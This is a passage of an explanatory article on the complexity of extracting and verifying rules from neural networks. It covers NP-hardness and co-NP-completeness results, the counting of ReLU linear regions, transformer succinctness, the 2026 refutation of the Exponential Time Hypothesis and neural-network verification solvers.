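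(a or b or c) and (not a or not b or not c)

Each bracket is called a clause and joins three conditions with "or". Six of the eight combinations satisfy this formula, but with hundreds of variables there are far too many to try. Three further classes matter here:

- NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a proof that a program can check in polynomial time. For 3-SAT, the proof is a combination that satisfies the formula.
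- co-NP contains the questions for which every "no" has such a proof. "Does this rule hold for every input?" is an example, because one counterexample proves that it doesn't.
- #P contains the matching counting problems, such as how many combinations satisfy a formula.

A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP translates into it in polynomial time, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. "Hard" and "complete" work the same way for the other classes. Since 3-SAT is NP-complete, a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in NP, and P would equal NP. Most researchers believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it. An NP-hardness proof therefore rules out a polynomial-time method only if P and NP differ.

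### Finding a short set of rules

According to Zhou's summary, Golea showed in 1996 that extracting rules from a trained network is NP-hard in many cases, and so is learning rules directly from data. Fitting a surrogate to the network's outputs therefore doesn't avoid the difficulty. Programs such as C4.5 and TREPAN are fast because they choose one test at a time, but they can't guarantee the smallest tree.

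A method that always found a network's shortest exact rules in polynomial time would also solve 3-SAT in polynomial time. Any 3-SAT formula can be converted into a network with one step unit per clause, which fires when at least one of the clause's three conditions is true, and an output unit that fires when all the clause units do. This network fires on exactly the input combinations that satisfy the formula. If there are none, its shortest exact rule set is "the network never fires", so finding the shortest rules would show whether the formula can be satisfied.

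Allowing longer rules doesn't help much. We can quickly check whether any path in a decision diagram ends in "fires", however long the diagram is, so a fast way to convert every network into a diagram would also solve 3-SAT quickly. The same is true of decision trees and lists of conjunctions. Exact translation can be fast if the result is a nested formula that mirrors the network, as with the Łukasiewicz networks, but questions about the formula are as hard to answer as questions about the network.

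The argument does not apply to approximate rules, but these can miss rare exceptions. Suppose a network encodes a formula with 100 variables, and only one combination of values satisfies it. The rule "the network never fires" is then wrong on only one of about 10³⁰ inputs, so its fidelity is almost perfect, and no realistic sample would reveal the exception.

### Checking a rule

The construction above uses step units and inputs of 0 or 1. In a ReLU network the inputs can also be fractions, so a variable might count as half true. Wurm deals with this by using a small group of ReLUs that keeps every value between 0 and 1:

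f(z) = ReLU(ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1))

This returns 0 when z is below 0, 1 when z is above 1, and z itself in between. The network works as follows:

1. Each variable has an input x between 0 and 1.
2. The network calculates f(2x − 1) for the variable and f(1 − 2x) for its negation. At most one of these is above 0, so a variable and its negation can't both count as true.
3. For each clause, it adds up the values of the three conditions and applies f to the sum.
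4. It adds up the values of all q clauses, subtracts q − 1 and applies a ReLU.

The output can reach 1 only if every clause has the value 1. For the formula above, which has two clauses, some inputs give these results:

| Inputs a, b, c | First clause | Second clause | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0.25, 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1, 0.75, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

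If fractional inputs give an output of 1, every clause has at least one condition with a value above 0. Rounding the inputs to 0 or 1 makes those conditions true, so the rounded inputs satisfy the formula. The rule "if every input is between 0 and 1, the output stays below 1" therefore holds exactly when the formula can't be satisfied.

The rule is extremely simple, so the difficulty must lie in the network, which doesn't have to be large. A formula with n variables and q clauses needs a network with 6n + 3q + 1 ReLUs, which is 1,801 units for 100 variables and 400 clauses.

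To prove that the problem is co-NP-complete, Wurm also has to show that every false rule has a short disproof. The disproof lists which units are active at a counterexample and which of the rule's conditions the counterexample meets. Once these are fixed, the remaining constraints are linear, so a program can find a counterexample in polynomial time. The same argument works for propositional, oblique and M-of-N rules, so in this sense none of the three is harder to check than the others.

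Wurm proves the same for Boolean networks, but the proof for propositional rules puts the whole 3-SAT formula into the rule's condition and gives the rule a conclusion that can never be true. This shows only that complicated rules are hard to check. The network of clause units is better evidence because its rule is only "the network never fires".

Wurm interprets vague rules such as "if x₂ is large, the output is large" as monotonicity rules, which state that changing certain inputs in a given direction never lowers the output. He shows that checking these rules is also co-NP-complete. It is also co-NP-hard to decide whether a set of propositional rules contradicts itself, or whether it determines the output for every input, even though neither question involves a particular network.

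Wurm knew of no earlier attempt to verify extracted rules, but Thrun's interval analysis, which does this, dates from 1994. It can fail to confirm rules that are true. If P and NP differ, every polynomial-time checker that never accepts a false rule must fail to confirm some true ones.

### Counting regions

A complete list of linear regions describes a ReLU network exactly, so it would be useful to know its length in advance. In *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) found six definitions of a region in the literature. One of their examples, with six hidden units, has seven, five, four or three regions depending on the definition. They proved that counting regions exactly is #P-hard under all six definitions, even with one hidden layer.

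A small network illustrates both the definitions and the difficulty:

output = ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y − z) + ReLU(z − x)

This is the largest of the three inputs minus the smallest. Three units allow eight activation patterns, but all three can't be active together, because that would require x > y, y > z and z > x. Six patterns correspond to the six possible orders of the inputs. In the remaining pattern, no unit is active, which happens only when all three inputs are equal. The function therefore has seven regions if we count every pattern that can occur, or six if we count only regions with volume.

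When there are many inputs and the units compare only some of the pairs, counting the regions means counting the ways to choose the larger member of each compared pair without creating a cycle. This problem is known to be #P-hard.

A program can at least decide in polynomial time whether a network with one hidden layer has more than one region. Stargalla and colleagues show that this is NP-hard for networks with two or more hidden layers. Checking whether a network is linear everywhere can therefore be much harder than checking whether it is linear on the data, as some of Monke and colleagues' networks were. With two or more hidden layers, a polynomial-time program also can't estimate the number of regions, even to within an exponential factor, unless common assumptions are wrong.

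For three of the six definitions, a program can count the regions using only polynomial memory. It doesn't have to store all the regions, though it may still need exponential time.

### When the description itself is too long

Parity with eight inputs needs 128 plain rules, whatever method finds them. Results of this kind don't depend on whether P equals NP, because they concern the length of the answer. In *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) prove a far more extreme result for transformers with hard attention, where each head reads only the position with the highest score. For some languages, the size of the transformer grows polynomially with a number N, while the smallest finite automaton needs at least about 2^(2^N) states.

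The proof works because a transformer can check the record of a long count without doing the counting. In simplified form, each string is a series of rows, each a binary number with 2^N digits. Every digit carries an N-bit label that gives its column. The transformer accepts a string only if the first row is all 0s, each later row is one more than the row before, and the last row is all 1s. To check a digit, an attention head finds the most recent earlier position with the same label, which holds the digit directly above. The labels have only N bits, so the transformer can stay small, but the shortest string it accepts must list every binary number of 2^N digits.

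| N | Digits per row | Rows in the shortest accepted string |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 5 | 32 | about 4.3 billion |
| 8 | 256 | about 10⁷⁷ |

An automaton whose shortest accepted string is this long must be large, because it needs more states than that string has symbols. Otherwise it would visit some state twice while reading the string, and cutting out the symbols between the two visits would give a shorter string that it also accepts.

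A faster algorithm can't shrink this output, even if P equals NP, because it would still have to write down every state. A different kind of description can be shorter, though. Bergsträßer and colleagues show that every transformer of this type has an equivalent, at most exponentially long formula in linear temporal logic. This logic adds words such as "since" and "until" to the usual "and", "or" and "not". For the strings ab, abab, ababab and so on, one such formula means that the last letter is b, every b comes straight after an a, and every a except the first comes straight after a b.

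Some of the languages also require exponentially large recurrent networks. A recurrent network with D hidden values of k bits each has an equivalent automaton with at most 2^(kD) states, so a smaller network would give an automaton with too few states.

The same construction makes rules about transformers hard to check. Deciding whether a hard-attention transformer accepts any string is EXPSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with exponential memory. Deciding whether two such transformers accept the same strings is equally hard. No polynomial-time method exists for either problem, whether or not P equals NP. Both questions take polynomial time for deterministic finite automata, so converting a transformer to one makes them easier to answer, but the automaton can be too large to build.

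It is unclear how much this matters for trained language models. The transformers in the proof are built to count, and the evidence is mixed on whether training produces such compact solutions. Bergsträßer and colleagues leave open the corresponding question for ordinary attention, which averages over many positions. Real models can also process only a limited number of tokens. For N = 5, a model limited to a million tokens would reject every input it could process, so an automaton with one state would describe it perfectly.

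### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

NP-hardness does not determine where a problem's running time falls between polynomial time and 2ⁿ steps. To be more precise, researchers often assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Impagliazzo and Paturi introduced in 1999. It states that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps.

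In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it. Lance Fortnow explains the result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from a polynomial factor, OpenAI's algorithm takes

2^(O(n × log log n / √(log n)))

steps, where the O hides a constant. The exponent grows more slowly than n, so it eventually falls below cn for every c. The algorithm works for clauses of any fixed length, so a stronger version of the hypothesis, SETH, falls as well. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another algorithm, whose core an internal research model found without human input. Both algorithms also count the satisfying combinations, and both results have proofs in the proof checker Lean.

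Stargalla and colleagues used ETH to derive lower bounds on the running time for deeper networks. ETH also implied that checking a rule can take time exponential in the number of units, because Wurm's networks are only a few times larger than the formulas they encode. ETH no longer supports either result. As Fortnow points out, the consequences of a false hypothesis may still be true, but they now need other proofs.

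The other results don't use ETH and are unaffected.

| Result | What must be true for it to rule out fast methods | Effect of the refutation |
|---|---|---|
| Finding rules is NP-hard in many cases | P and NP differ | none |
| Checking a rule is co-NP-complete | P and NP differ | none |
| Counting regions is #P-hard | some counting problems in #P need more than polynomial time | none |
| Running-time bounds for regions of deeper networks | ETH | no longer supported |
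| Some automata are doubly exponentially larger than transformers | nothing | none |

Is P ≠ NP any safer than ETH was? Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces notes written two years earlier on why people believed several such conjectures. For two of them, about finding three numbers that add up to zero and about shortest paths in a graph, the main evidence was that many people had failed to find faster algorithms. Both conjectures were disproved in October 2026, so failed attempts now look like weaker evidence. The notes also give another reason to believe P ≠ NP, that a polynomial-time method for 3-SAT would give one for every problem in NP. That reason still stands, although it is not a proof.

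Proving that a problem needs exhaustive search would be harder still, because the proof has to cover every possible algorithm. A journal article claimed to show that SAT, the general form of 3-SAT, needs close to 2ⁿ steps. In *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"*, Allender and Williams (2025) objected that the article made an unwarranted assumption about all SAT algorithms, and discoveries in 2026 showed that such assumptions are risky.

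### Why faster 3-SAT need not beat trying every input

For a network with n binary inputs, exhaustive search checks a rule by running the network 2ⁿ times. To use a 3-SAT algorithm instead, we first have to translate the network into a formula, and this adds a variable for every internal gate. If a gate h computes "x and y", for example, the formula needs these clauses:

(not h or x) and (not h or y) and (h or not x or not y)

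A step unit with many inputs needs many gates, because the formula has to add up the weighted inputs. For example, a network might have 20 binary inputs and 100 hidden units, with every weight −1 or +1. Adding 20 bits takes roughly 100 gates, so the hidden layer adds about 10,000 variables to the formula. Trying every input takes 2²⁰ runs, or about a million. To match that, a 3-SAT algorithm would have to solve a formula with more than 10,000 variables in about 2²⁰ steps, where the exponent is only about 0.2% of the number of variables.

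The refutation shows that this percentage eventually approaches zero, but extremely slowly. As a rough illustration, suppose the hidden constant is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2. For 10,000 variables, the exponent is then slightly larger than the number of variables, so there is no saving. To bring the bound below 2ⁿ for a network with ten gates per input, the exponent would have to be less than one-eleventh of the number of variables, which takes a formula with about 2^26,000 variables. In fully connected networks, the number of gates per input usually grows with the size of the network. If it grows in proportion to the number of inputs, the bound always stays above 2ⁿ.

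Fortnow makes the same point about Subset Sum and Traveling Salesman. Their best algorithms still take roughly 2^(n/2) and 2ⁿ steps, respectively, because translating either problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

The new algorithm doesn't help in practice, even for 3-SAT itself. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the faster of the two versions in OpenAI's paper is still an exhaustive search for every formula with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

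### What solvers can check

Practical solvers rely on other methods. Many of those for ReLU networks calculate bounds for each unit, much as Thrun did, and split the problem into cases when the bounds are too loose. The network worked by hand in the section on linear regions shows how this works:

h₁ = ReLU(x + y − 2)

h₂ = ReLU(x − y)

h₃ = ReLU(h₁ − 2h₂ + 1)

The network accepts an input when h₃ is above 2. Bounds are enough to check the rule "if x and y are both between 0 and 1, the network rejects". Under those conditions, x + y − 2 is never above 0, so h₁ is 0 and h₃ is at most 1.

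The rule "if y is at most 1.5, the network rejects" covers far more inputs, because x can be anything. Separate bounds now fail, since they allow h₁ to be large while h₂ is 0. The solver therefore splits on whether h₂ is active, and then, in one half, on whether h₁ is:

- If x ≤ y, then h₂ is 0 and x + y is at most 3. So h₁ is at most 1 and h₃ at most 2.
- If x > y and h₁ is inactive, h₃ is below 1.
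- If x > y and h₁ is active, the total for h₃ is 3y − x − 1, which is less than 2y − 1 and therefore below 2.

The solver proves the rule by checking three cases instead of eight activation patterns. If we raise the limit on y to 1.6, it can find a counterexample at x = y = 1.6, where h₃ is 2.2. It may also run out of time, which leaves the rule unproved. The user therefore learns whether the rule is proved, disproved or undecided, which a fidelity score does not show.

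The costs of checking one rule compare as follows, for n binary inputs or u ReLU units.

| Method | What it adds | What it enumerates | Time | Memory | Exact? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every input | nothing | 2ⁿ inputs | 2ⁿ runs of the network | one result at a time | yes |
| Translation into SAT | a variable and clauses for each gate | combinations the solver can't rule out | can be exponential | the formula and the solver's working | yes |
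| Bounds and splitting | bounds for every unit | cases created by splitting | up to 2^u cases | the bounds and the unsettled cases | yes, if it finishes and controls rounding errors |

Developers compare their solvers at the annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on the 2025 round, and *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) announced the seventh for July 2026 in Lisbon. According to the VNN-COMP website, participants can propose networks and properties to check, and the organisers run the solvers on Amazon's cloud computers. A property typically limits the inputs and makes a claim about the outputs, so it has the same form as an extracted rule.

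Bergsträßer and colleagues describe the past decade's progress on feedforward networks as substantial. This is consistent with Wurm's proof, which concerns the hardest networks of a given size, while the competition uses networks that somebody chose. The progress doesn't mean that solvers can check most extracted rules. Many of the properties used to test solvers concern small changes to a single input, which leave most units either always active or always inactive. An extracted rule usually covers a much larger area, where more units can be either active or inactive, so the solver may have to split the problem into cases many more times.

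Bergsträßer and colleagues consider verification of transformers still largely infeasible. They suggest looking for types of transformer that can't hold the enormous counters used in their proof. The problem is already somewhat easier if every head attends only to earlier positions and breaks ties by choosing the leftmost one. Deciding whether such a transformer accepts at least one input is in NEXP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that a program can check in exponential time.
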